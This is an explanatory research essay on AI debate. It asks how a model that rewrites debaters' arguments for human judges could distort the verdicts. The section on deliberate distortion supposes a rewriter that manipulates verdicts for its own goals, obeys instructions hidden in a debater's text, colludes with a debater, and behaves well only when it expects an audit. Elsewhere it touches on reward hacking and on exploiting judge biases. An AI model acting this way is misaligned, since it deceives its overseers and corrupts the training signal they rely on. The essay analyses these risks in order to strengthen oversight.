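# Manipulation risks when an AI model standardises arguments for human judges in AI debate

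## AI debate and the proposal to standardise arguments

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot settle alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposite answers to a question. A judge, who usually knows less about the subject than either debater, reads the exchange and decides which is right. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to follow the argument rather than work out the answer from scratch.

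Human judges respond to the tone, length and order of arguments as well as to the evidence. Standardisation is a proposal to make their verdicts more consistent. Another model, the rewriter, converts the debaters' arguments into a common form before the judge reads them. The judge then learns about the debate only through the rewriter. A rewriter that makes mistakes, is biased towards one side or is influenced by a debater can decide the outcome without the judge noticing.

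### How a debate runs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game. Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, answers and statements, and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so each has an incentive to point out the other's errors.

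"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters never discuss the beaches or the weather in February. They follow a single line of attack and reply, and if both are strong and choose their best moves, its outcome is evidence about how the other lines would have ended.

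Irving and colleagues make this precise by replacing the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If one system offers a statement x and H checks it, they can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), or "is there a statement that H accepts?", which make up the complexity class NP. If an opponent then replies with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), or "is there a statement that H accepts whatever the reply?" If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The result assumes perfect play and a judge who applies H without error to the statements the debaters actually made. With human judges, debate depends on the empirical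 claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

The verdict is also a training signal. The winning debater receives a reward, and reinforcement learning makes similar arguments more common. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. A systematic error in the human verdicts would then spread to many debates that no person reads. Some recent work uses no human judges in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained through debate before an AI judge showed less reward hacking than under ordinary training from AI feedback. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task properly.

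### What debate does for human judges

Researchers compare debate with consultancy to find out what the opponent contributes. In consultancy, a single AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge can question it but hears no opposing argument. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran both protocols on comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the AI experts could read and the judges could not. Consultancy is risky because the judge's accuracy depends heavily on which answer the consultant defends. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) gave AI judges claims about Covid-19 and the climate. A consultant arguing for the truth raised accuracy, while one arguing for a falsehood cut it sharply. Debate brought smaller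 gains but was more robust.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the most recent test on people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about technical subjects such as mirror life, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. One pair concerned whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides over three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn. Non-experts chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

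Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments over five experiments. In their main result, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 judges who answered about the exact point debated. About 21% of these judges moved from the wrong statement to the right one, and about 4% moved the other way. Among the 80 judges who talked to a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

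The contrast is encouraging, but the debate group had more room to improve because it started below the 50% expected from guessing, while the consultancy group started just above it. An accuracy of 57.6% on a choice between two statements also means that about two in five verdicts were still wrong.

AI judges benefit less reliably from debate. In the same paper, debate significantly helped GPT-5.2 when the researchers had not planted a belief in it, but not Claude Sonnet 4 or the Gemini models. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that when the debaters hold no information that the judge lacks, debate does not consistently beat asking an AI judge the question directly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a benefit only where the debaters were better than the judge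 at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

If a judge's verdict is used to train AI systems, it matters what influences it besides the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with short detective stories whose culprits are known. In each debate, one AI system accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both drew on the same story and were told not to invent facts. Liu and colleagues then regenerated one side's arguments and rebuttals using one of four rhetorical interventions and left the other side's text unchanged. Each of the four stories had one plain version and sixteen manipulated ones, for a total of 68 dialogues. Each of 369 participants read one dialogue and named the culprit.

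The interventions helped the culprit's accuser in half of the manipulated dialogues and the innocent suspect's accuser in the other half, so the analysis can separate the pull of the rhetoric from the pull of the truth. On average, judgments shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). The definition of that figure makes it look smaller than it is. Liu and colleagues fit a logistic model in which α stands for the judges' baseline leaning towards one side and β for the effect of the manipulation, and report

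Δ = ½ [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)],

where σ turns log-odds into a probability. Δ is therefore half of the full swing. Taking the intervention away from one debater and giving it to the other changes the first debater's chance of winning by about 17 points.

For any single intervention the evidence is much thinner.

| Intervention | What the debater does | What differs from the plain version | Shift in points (95% interval) |
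|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Adds a further reason, with its facts and an explanation | Content and length | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |
| Anchoring | Opens with one chosen interpretation and returns to it in the rebuttal | Placement and emphasis | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Jargon | Restates ordinary facts in legal or forensic language | Wording only | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
| Fallacy | Links the same facts to the conclusion by a faulty step, such as generalising from one incident | The inference | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |

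Every interval includes zero. The sample was large enough to detect an average effect but too small to show which kinds of rhetoric produce it.

Liu and colleagues also filtered the manipulated dialogues before showing them to people. They tested each one on six AI judges, kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, and regenerated the rest. The 8.6 points therefore come from dialogues that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and unselected dialogues would probably have a smaller effect. A debater in training would also keep the rhetoric that wins, so the selection is partly realistic. But Liu and colleagues told their models which strategies to use, and did not study whether debaters would adopt them without being told to.

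The easiest remedy is to tell judges to ignore rhetoric, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did by including the line "Ignore persuasive language" in the prompt for one of their AI judges. This may not help human judges much, since only 30% of Liu and colleagues' participants could say afterwards which side had used the rhetoric. Those who could were less likely to choose that side (48%, against 63% of the others). Liu and colleagues recommend checklists and scoring rubrics, so that judges weigh the evidence, the logic and the replies one at a time. Standardisation differs from both remedies because it changes the debaters' words.

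Standardising arguments is meant to do more than reduce the influence of rhetoric. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that oversight methods such as debate depend on stability, meaning that a small change in the input should not produce a drastically different output. The institute knew of no earlier work testing this on human subjects. The agenda also cites studies in which malicious debaters won by using ambiguous language. A standard form might make such ambiguity easier to spot. In a separate account of its research, UK AISI puts biased and context-sensitive judgement first among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

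### Three ways to standardise an argument

The three forms are easiest to compare on one example. Here is an invented argument, loosely based on a stolen-necklace story that Liu and colleagues used, in the voice of a debater who likes jargon:

> Access analysis places Fiona in the bedroom during the relevant period, so she probably removed the necklace.

Paraphrase changes the wording and tone and aims to keep the meaning:

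> Fiona was in the bedroom around the time the necklace disappeared, so she probably took it.

The paraphrase removes the forensic tone and the words "access analysis". Losing those words is harmless if no analysis took place, but it hurts the debater if one did. Even a one-line paraphrase requires the rewriter to decide what counts as style.

Reconstruction sets the argument out as numbered premises and a conclusion:

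> 1. Fiona was in the bedroom around the time the necklace disappeared.
> 2. Whoever was in the bedroom around that time probably took the necklace.
> 3. Therefore, Fiona probably took the necklace.

The debater never stated premise 2. It is an implicit premise, an assumption the argument needs for its conclusion to follow, and the rewriter has supplied it. The judge can now see where the argument is weak, since other people may also have gone into the room.

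Formalisation translates the argument into a logical language that a machine can check. Let B(x) mean that x was in the bedroom around that time, let T(x) mean that x took the necklace, and let f stand for Fiona:

> B(f)
> ∀x (B(x) → T(x))
> Therefore T(f)

A proof checker, a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises, will accept this argument. But it checks only that step, so the judge must still decide whether Fiona was in the room. The word "probably" is also missing, because ordinary first-order logic has no symbol for it. Without it, the second line means that anyone who went in is a thief.

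Of the four interventions in the experiment, jargon is the only one that paraphrase would clearly remove, and jargon alone may have no effect. Paraphrase cannot drop the extra reason in a verbose argument without deleting something the debater claimed, and a faithful paraphrase of a fallacy is still a fallacy. Anchoring also survives if the rewriter works sentence by sentence and keeps the order. Reconstruction and formalisation should counter more of the interventions, because they impose their own order and make the inference explicit, but they can do so only by leaving more decisions to the rewriter.

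None of the three would address the order of speaking, which may matter more than any of the rhetoric. Liu and colleagues' participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the speaking order never varied within a story, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and some of the gap may come from how hard the stories were.

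### Who reads what

In the original game, the judge reads the debaters' own statements. Under standardisation, the debaters still answer each other's original statements and the rewriter reads all of them, but the judge reads only the rewrites. In the notation above, the judge evaluates H(q, R(x), R(y)) instead of H(q, x, y), where R is whatever the rewriter does to a statement. A debater who would have won on the originals can therefore lose on the rewrites. Only the rewriter sees both versions, unless the designers also show the rewrites to the debaters or let the judge consult the originals.

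Searches of arXiv, the preprint server where most of this research appears, found no experiment that puts a rewriter between AI debaters and human judges. The components for such an experiment do exist. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) describes systems of several language models that turn plain text into a graph of claims and the relations between them, and then into a formal model. Nobody appears to have measured how such a conversion affects the verdicts of people judging a debate.

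Two related experiments, both with AI judges, give some idea of the effect of standardising style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examined self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own answers when it acts as judge. A third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote the answers of two competing models in one shared style. The self-preference score fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3% to 1.4% for Llama-3.1-70B. The shared style removed much of the bias but not all of it, perhaps because the judge was also responding to the content. The experiment used separate answers rather than debate arguments, so no debater stood to lose from a bad rewrite.

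*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) comes closer to debate. A language model generated new arguments from the standpoint of each speaker in a debate, and most of the speakers were human. A formula combined scores for those arguments with a second model's own estimate from the original transcript. This method picked the right outcome 78.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the first model and 77.0% for the second when each worked directly from the transcript. The gain over the second model alone is small, and no judge in that comparison had to rely on the generated arguments without the original transcript. The first model could also add new reasons, which a rewriter should not do. In most of the datasets, the "right outcome" was the side that had won over an audience or a court, so the figures are weak evidence of whether a judge reading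 rewrites would find the truth.

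## How a rewriter's errors can decide a debate

Here a and b now stand for everything the two debaters write about the question q. With a rewriter R, the judge's verdict is H(q, R(a), R(b)) instead of H(q, a, b). If R changes only the wording, the two verdicts should differ only where the wording was swaying the judge. If R changes a claim that the outcome depends on, the judge can reason correctly about R(a) and R(b) and still pick the wrong debater.

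### What debate's guarantees assume

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines when a debate works. The debaters exchange messages that all parties can read, and the judge reaches a verdict from the question and those messages. If the right answer is yes, the honest debater arguing for yes must win with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does. If it is no, the honest debater arguing for no must keep the probability of a yes verdict at or below s. Since c is above one half and s is below it, the designers can make errors as rare as they like by running the debate many times and taking the majority verdict. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which the judge rules on the debaters' own transcript and the debater who proposes an answer has a winning strategy only if the answer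 is correct.

These conditions account for any trick by a dishonest debater, but not for a third party that alters the honest debater's messages before they reach the judge. Repeating the debate does not help if R misstates the honest case so badly that its chance of winning falls below one half, because the majority over many repeats will then almost certainly be wrong.

Defenders of standardisation could count the rewriter as part of the judge, since people misread things too. A debate before the combined judge H(q, R(a), R(b)) is still a well-defined game with a best strategy for each side. But the PSPACE theorem only establishes that for each problem in the class there is some judge under whom the best play gives the right answer. The designers would have to show that a person reading this rewriter's output is such a judge, and evidence about people reading original arguments does not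 settle that.

A small change by the rewriter may be enough to decide a debate. Irving and colleagues explain how a debate can settle a count of prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She must split her total, so she puts four primes between 1 and 8 and three between 9 and 16. Bob says the second figure is wrong. Alice splits that figure, Bob again picks the half with the false count, and eventually Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge checks 15 and Bob wins. If the rewriter presents that last exchange as a dispute about 13, which is prime, Alice wins. Because a debate follows a single line of argument, its result depends heavily on the last exchange.

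More efficient protocols make this problem worse. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, a fixed number of human judgements is enough to check a computation of any practical length. Their example is a long contract of which a person reads only a few sentences, and they note that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions. A rewriter told to tidy punctuation might remove the comma in dispute.

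The rewriter also handles evidence, so it can misstate a quotation or figure that neither debater falsified. Irving and colleagues write that debate only works if the context debaters reveal "cannot be a lie". Their image games meet this condition because debaters reveal pixels of a picture the judge cannot see, and nobody can fake a pixel. Standardisation can break the condition even when both debaters are honest.

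In the worst case, R ignores a and b and writes whatever pair of texts will produce its target verdict. The debaters then have no influence, because R supplies both sides of the argument. In the complexity analogy, debate falls from PSPACE back to NP, the class for a single system with no opponent. The closest experiments are on consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews them and notes that many errors by human judges arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A judge facing an adversarial rewriter would probably be worse off than one facing a consultant, because the judge cannot question the rewriter and believes that an opponent has already tested each claim.

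### Random, side-dependent and deliberate distortion

Most distortion will be less extreme. Suppose judges are right about the arguments they read 80% of the time, and the rewriter reverses the decisive step in 15% of debates. In those debates, a judge who understands the text correctly picks the wrong debater, so accuracy falls to 20%.

If the reversals are random, and affect each side and each kind of question equally often, the honest debater still wins 71% of debates before a single judge (0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2). The debaters can therefore still learn that honesty wins more often than dishonesty. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) rely on this kind of averaging in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out the argument a developer would need to make that a debate-trained system is safe. They expect random errors in human judgement to average out over training, leaving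 only systematic errors as a concern.

Distortion that depends on the side being argued does not cancel out. Suppose the same reversals all occur on questions where the rewriter disbelieves the true answer, and that these questions make up 15% of the total. Overall accuracy is still 71%, but the honest debater wins only one in five debates on those questions. Training would then teach the debaters to defend the false answer on such questions.

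A rewriter manipulates deliberately when it chooses its changes for their effect on the verdict. It might do so to serve a goal of its own, to follow an instruction hidden in a debater's text, or to help a debater it is coordinating with. It can alter only the sentence that decides the debate, so the share of sentences changed is a poor measure of the harm. It can also behave well whenever it expects an audit. Random sampling of rewrites should reveal a careless or biased rewriter, given enough samples, but it could easily miss one that manipulates rarely and at the right moment.

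### Five judges who read the same rewrite

The usual remedy for unreliable judges is to use more judges. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, because a single judge may too readily believe an argument whose conclusion sounds right. How well this works depends on whether the judges' errors are independent.

We can compare the rewriter above with no standardisation. We assume that a judge who reads the original arguments errs 30% of the time, and that judges of the same debate err independently. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of debates. A majority of five judges errs in 16.3% of debates.

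With standardisation, each judge errs 20% of the time in the 85% of debates where the rewriter preserves the decisive step, and 80% of the time in the 15% where it distorts that step. Two judges agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time in both groups, since the formula is the same whether judges are mostly right or mostly wrong. A single judge's error rate falls slightly, to 0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 29%, so standardisation looks like an improvement on both measures. But a majority of five errs in 5.8% of the undistorted debates and 94.2% of the distorted ones, or 19.1% overall.

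| Judges in the panel | Majority errs, original arguments | Majority errs, rewritten arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 22.3% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 19.1% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 15.0% |

When judges read the original arguments, the panel's error rate shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, but when they read rewritten arguments it approaches 15%, the share of debates in which most judges are misled. This can happen even if the distortions vary randomly between debates and favour neither side overall, because every judge in a given debate reads the same distorted text.

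Agreement is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. Someone who saw 68% agreement and assumed the judges were independent and usually right would infer an error rate of 20%, but the actual rate is 29%. Unanimity is even more misleading. Standardisation raises the share of debates in which all five judges agree from 17% to 33%, but it also raises the share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong from 1.4% to 15%.

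If the designers choose among rewriters by how much judges agree, a rewriter that makes everyone misread an argument in the same way scores as well as one that makes everyone understand it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of a similar effect in research by AI systems, where optimisation leaves behind mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. To rule out shared misreadings, the designers have to score verdicts on questions whose answers they already know.

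The example is unfair to standardisation in one respect, because judges of original arguments also share biases and so do not err independently. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues identify such biases as a source of systematic error in oversight, and Carro and colleagues mention the term "judge hacking" for AI systems learning to exploit them. A large panel does better with the rewriter if the originals mislead most judges in more than 15% of debates and the rewriter prevents those errors. The comparison depends on how many shared errors standardisation removes and how many it adds, and nobody has measured either number.

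Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, propose making a result less dependent on individual human errors by asking several people and taking the majority, or by rephrasing the question. Asking several people helps little if they all read the same rewrite. Rephrasing is more promising, because each judge could receive a version from a different rewriter. This helps only to the extent that the rewriters distort different arguments, and they may not, because *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that AI systems that share weights, data and training are likely to make correlated errors. Giving some judges the original arguments would more reliably prevent the same distortion from reaching every judge.

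### An allowance for wrong answers

Another approach is to design a debate that works even though some human answers will be wrong. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) starts from an ideal procedure that would explore every argument and counterargument and ask a human a question at the end of each branch. Running it in full would be impractical, so debate serves as a shortcut. Irving then assumes that humans are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions those are.

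The protocol turns this assumption into a rule. Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to defeat it. Bob chooses a classifier that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions, measured on μ. Whenever a human answers a marked question in the debate, Bob may replace the answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives an ε-fraction of errors.

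Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite 100 answers. If Alice's claim needs twenty particular answers all to favour her, Bob can make her lose by overwriting one of them. If it needs a majority of 300 answers and all 300 favour her, she wins because Bob can overwrite only 100.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related restriction differently. In its protocol, Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob can win at once by showing that the breakdown is too sensitive to small errors. If she relies on 50 out of 99 published papers, one bad paper overturns her claim, whereas if she relies on 66, at least 17 would have to be bad. The restriction would also limit the damage from a rewriter that misstates a few papers. But the debate still ends with a human judging one sub-claim, and if the rewriter misstates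 a true one, Bob can steer the debate to it and beat an honest Alice.

Irving's allowance could in principle cover a rewriter too. If judges answer at most a fraction ε₁ of the rewritten questions wrongly, and the rewriter changes the correct answer to at most a fraction ε₂ of the originals, then at most a fraction ε₁ + ε₂ of the original questions get wrong answers. But a larger allowance lets Bob overwrite more answers, so fewer true claims survive. Buhl and colleagues similarly make separate claims about AI judges trained to imitate people, one that the people's systematic error is bounded and another that the imitation's is. A safety case for standardised debate would need a further claim about the rewriter.

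### Which questions count towards ε

An error rate depends on which questions are counted. Irving distinguishes a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the sometimes very different distribution that trained debaters produce when they choose which questions reach the judge. Suppose judges err on 1% of natural questions, and debaters learn to end 60% of their debates on questions from that 1%. Judges would still err on only 1% of natural questions, but they would be wrong in 60% of debates. In general, if no question becomes more than k times as common as it was in the natural distribution, the error rate can rise from ε to at most kε. With ε at 1% and k at 20, the guaranteed maximum rises from 1% to 20%.

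In an experiment in the 2018 debate paper, two AI debaters claimed different digits for a handwritten image and took turns revealing pixels to an AI judge trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. With six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time, and its mistakes were spread across many digits. With six pixels chosen in debate, it was right 88.9% of the time, but the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. A 5 was especially easy to pass off as an 8, for example. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rules, which allowed debaters to reveal only nonzero pixels. Otherwise, an honest debater could have refuted a false 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white. An image classifier is very different from a human judge, but a standard form for arguments might exclude useful replies in the same way.

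A rewriter can shift the distribution even if the debaters do not. Consider an invented argument from the necklace case: "Fiona had no key, so she can't have got in." A reconstruction might read:

> 1. Unless a person had a key, that person did not enter the room.
> 2. It is not the case that Fiona had a key.
> 3. Therefore, Fiona did not enter the room.

The rewritten argument means much the same as the original, so a comparison of meanings would probably pass it, but the negations make it harder to follow. If judges often misread sentences like these, a rewriter that tends to produce them makes judges more likely to err on ordinary questions. A biased rewriter could use them only for the side it disfavours. Standardisation also turns many different arguments into the same few patterns, so one pattern that judges misread could cause errors in many debates.

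Designers can at least observe the shift. Irving notes that they can learn the distribution trained debaters produce by watching the debaters' behaviour, and the same holds for the rewriter's output. But designers may not know the natural distribution, and they cannot tell how often judges answer correctly just from knowing which questions judges receive.

### Whether anyone can measure ε

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI alignment, raised that last problem in a comment on Irving's post. Irving wants assumptions about humans that experiments can verify, but many questions that matter have no independent source of correct answers, so Dai could not see how an experiment would establish ε. Buhl and colleagues, who face the same difficulty, suggest comparing human judgement with known answers in fields such as mathematics and looking for known biases elsewhere. They accept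 that the mathematical results may not carry over to other fields and that some biases may be unknown.

Dai also doubted that many claims could still be proved under the allowance, and gave an example with a perfect judge. In it, the human is replaced by an imaginary oracle that always knows whether a given computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The programs relevant to that debate are a tiny share of all programs, so Bob can overwrite every relevant answer without exceeding ε. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Dai assumed that Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the question, which matches the more detailed protocol in Irving's post. This failure leaves true claims unproved without letting false ones through, but a protocol that rejects most true claims has little use.

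In his reply, Irving suggested two ways to set ε. Where more effort produces better answers, researchers who know μ can compare ordinary judges with larger teams that have more expertise and time. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly, an option he admitted "isn't amazing". This second method sets ε near the highest error rate the protocol can tolerate, but the true rate may be higher. Neither method solves the problem in the oracle example, because the relevant questions are so rare.

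In a comment on UK AISI's post about the safety case, Dai also worried that during training, debaters might present judges with kinds of questions they had never considered, or find an unusual input that "jailbreaks" a person as certain prompts defeat a language model's safeguards. Irving broadly agreed, and hoped for protocols that report uncertainty when the questions become too unfamiliar. A rewriter might block some of these inputs by rephrasing them in familiar language, but it could also produce new ones.

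The rewriter's share of the error should be easier to measure than the judge's, because experts can compare the original arguments with the rewrites without knowing the answer to the debate. The comparison has to begin with the originals, because if the larger teams in Irving's proposal read only the rewrites, they will make the same mistake as the ordinary judges, and their agreement with those judges will make ε look smaller than it is.

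## Paraphrases that change the meaning

Researchers have compared student essays, scientific paragraphs, product reviews and online arguments with models' rewrites of them, but they have not done this for AI debates. They usually asked a model to edit, improve or summarise the text. A rewriter in a debate would have the stricter task of changing the wording while keeping the meaning, so its error rate could be lower than many of the figures below.

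### What a faithful paraphrase keeps

An experiment in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) required edits that changed only a paper's presentation, which its instructions to an AI checker defined strictly. Every claim must keep the same strength and scope, so the editor may not add, remove or change a hedge. The editor also may not change numbers, citations or attributions, add or remove evidence, or bring in anything from another paragraph.

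Changing a single ordinary word can break these rules. *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026) gives the example of a study in which taking part in a programme "is associated with lower" later non-participation. A rewriter aiming for plain language may well prefer "reduces", which turns a correlation into a causal claim.

The invented examples below, from the necklace case, show four common changes and what each could do to a debate.

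| Change | Debater wrote | Judge reads | Effect on the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common word replaces a precise one | Fiona had access to the bedroom. | Fiona went into the bedroom. | The judge takes a possibility for a fact. |
| Two claims merge | Guests last saw the necklace at nine. Fiona left the table at nine. | Fiona left the table at nine, when the necklace disappeared. | The accuser gains a coincidence that the evidence does not establish. |
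| The emphasis moves | Fiona had a motive, but she was in the garden all evening. | Fiona was in the garden all evening, but she had a motive. | The facts are the same, but the sentence now leans towards guilt. |
| The position becomes more neutral | The footprints show that it was Tom. | The footprints raise questions about Tom. | The debater no longer seems to have made the accusation that the opponent is answering. |

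### How three models edited 86 essays

In March 2026, researchers published a comparison of how people and models edit the same argument. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from ArgRewrite V.2, a 2021 collection that predates ChatGPT. For each first draft, the collection also contains expert feedback and the student's second draft. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the feedback, and compared the results with the students' revisions.

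The experiment used five instructions: revise the essay, make a "minimal" edit, revise for grammar, complete the essay from its first paragraph, and expand it. Only the minimal and grammar edits resemble paraphrase. Even the minimal instruction was looser than its name suggests, since it told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. The grammar instruction did not forbid other changes, and none of the five told the model to preserve the meaning. The experiment therefore shows what these models did by default, and they might do better with more careful instructions.

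The models' minimal edits replaced much of the vocabulary. The researchers measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their word frequencies diverge. The models' edits averaged between 0.57 and 0.62, while the writers' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. The models' edits also increased adjective use by 40–87% and cut pronouns by 31–56%, whereas the writers typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

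The researchers checked for changes in meaning using embeddings, which represent texts as points in space, with similar texts close together. With the embedding model MiniLM, the grammar edits shifted essays by 0.039 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini. The minimal edits shifted them by 0.225 to 0.347, depending on the editing model and whether it saw the feedback. With a second embedding model, the grammar edits shifted essays by 0.010 to 0.042. The researchers found even the grammar edits concerning, but by this measure the minimal edits moved the essays several times as far.

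The writers' own revisions moved their essays in many directions, whereas the models tended to move essays in the same direction, toward what the researchers describe as support for self-driving cars. A shared drift like this could help whichever debater argues for the position the models shift text toward.

### What embedding distance can show

Let v(x) be the vector, or list of numbers, that an embedding model assigns to a draft, and v(x′) the vector for the edited version. The edit's effect is the difference u = v(x′) − v(x). The researchers plotted only two components of u, along the perpendicular directions p₁ and p₂ in which the texts varied most. The length of the plotted change is

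√((u·p₁)² + (u·p₂)²) ≤ ‖u‖,

where p₁ and p₂ have length 1 and ‖u‖ is the full distance. A short arrow on the plot can therefore hide a larger change in the directions left out.

A large shift in an essay's embedding is also hard to interpret, because embeddings respond to style and subject as well as to claims. A model that removes "I" and "my" from every essay may shift all the embeddings in the same direction, even if every conclusion stays the same. In a debate, the designers could want that loss of personal style. However, swapping the nouns in "the benefits outweigh the drawbacks" reverses the claim but keeps every word, so the embedding may barely change.

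The comparison with human revisions has a different weakness, which is that the writers were free to change their arguments. One writer's first draft was a balanced discussion of self-driving cars with some personal wariness about them. The second draft argued that society should not popularise them and added that they would destroy jobs. No paraphrase should change an argument that much, yet human revisions as a group moved less in the embedding space than the models' general revisions. For a rewriter in a debate, the right benchmark is no change in the claims.

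Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, give further reason to distrust general measures of similarity. They tested models on documents from 52 fields and built a separate scoring method for each field. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 is a serious error, even though almost all of the text stays the same. General measures, including a similarity judgement by GPT-5.4, explained at most 25% of the variation in the field-specific scores.

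Small changes can also accumulate. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to make hostile or unclear arguments more appropriate through edits that stayed close to the original sentences. They then fed its output back to it for 11 rounds. The share of edits that stayed close enough to the sentence being edited fell by only 0.068, but the similarity of the whole argument to the original fell by 0.243. A rewriter that works from its own earlier rewrites during a debate could drift in the same way, so it should start from the debaters' words every time.

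Human raters did not penalise this drift. When they compared versions for overall quality, they ranked the eleventh-round version first in 82% of cases. The preference is reasonable because the task was to improve the arguments, but it means designers cannot use readers' preferences to choose a faithful rewriter.

### Inside a grammar edit

The edited essays contain changes that the distances cannot show. In one example from the March 2026 experiment, a model revising for grammar deleted "perhaps" and reversed the claim about whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Neither change corrected the grammar, and together they turned a suggestion into an assertion of the opposite view.

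Suppose a debater who wants to keep self-driving cars out of a city writes, "Perhaps the drawbacks outweigh the benefits." After the same two changes, the judge reads, "The benefits outweigh the drawbacks," and the debater appears to have conceded. The opponent, who has read the original, replies that the drawbacks are smaller than the benefits, and the judge sees two debaters agreeing.

Deleting only "perhaps" would distort the argument more subtly. The debater would seem to make a firm claim on evidence that supports only a tentative one, and the opponent could win by raising a reasonable doubt that the original wording had allowed for.

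The researchers also printed grammar edits by GPT-5 mini in full. The table compares passages from two of them, both edits of texts by authors sceptical of self-driving cars.

| Author's draft | GPT-5 mini's grammar edit | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests are "proving that the hassle creates more danger" | Tests "suggest the hassle may create more danger" | A firm claim becomes tentative |
| The cars "will be more of a hindrance" than a help | They are "likely" to be so "in the near term" | The prediction gains a hedge and a time limit |
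| Time and energy should go to ordinary cars and driver education | The same, "while continuing cautious, well-regulated testing" | The author appears to accept further testing |
| The cars "would be electric" | "if self-driving cars are electric" | An assumption becomes a condition |
| "One point to support" the cars | "One strong argument in favor" | The other side's point gains strength |
| Washington, D.C. and four states are running tests | "Several states", including Washington, D.C. | The edit introduces a factual error |

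Most of these changes weaken the author's case, but they could still help a debater, because a weaker claim is easier to defend. However, if the question is whether self-driving cars will do more harm than good in the long run, a prediction limited to "the near term" no longer answers it. An alert opponent can also attack the factual error, which the debater never wrote.

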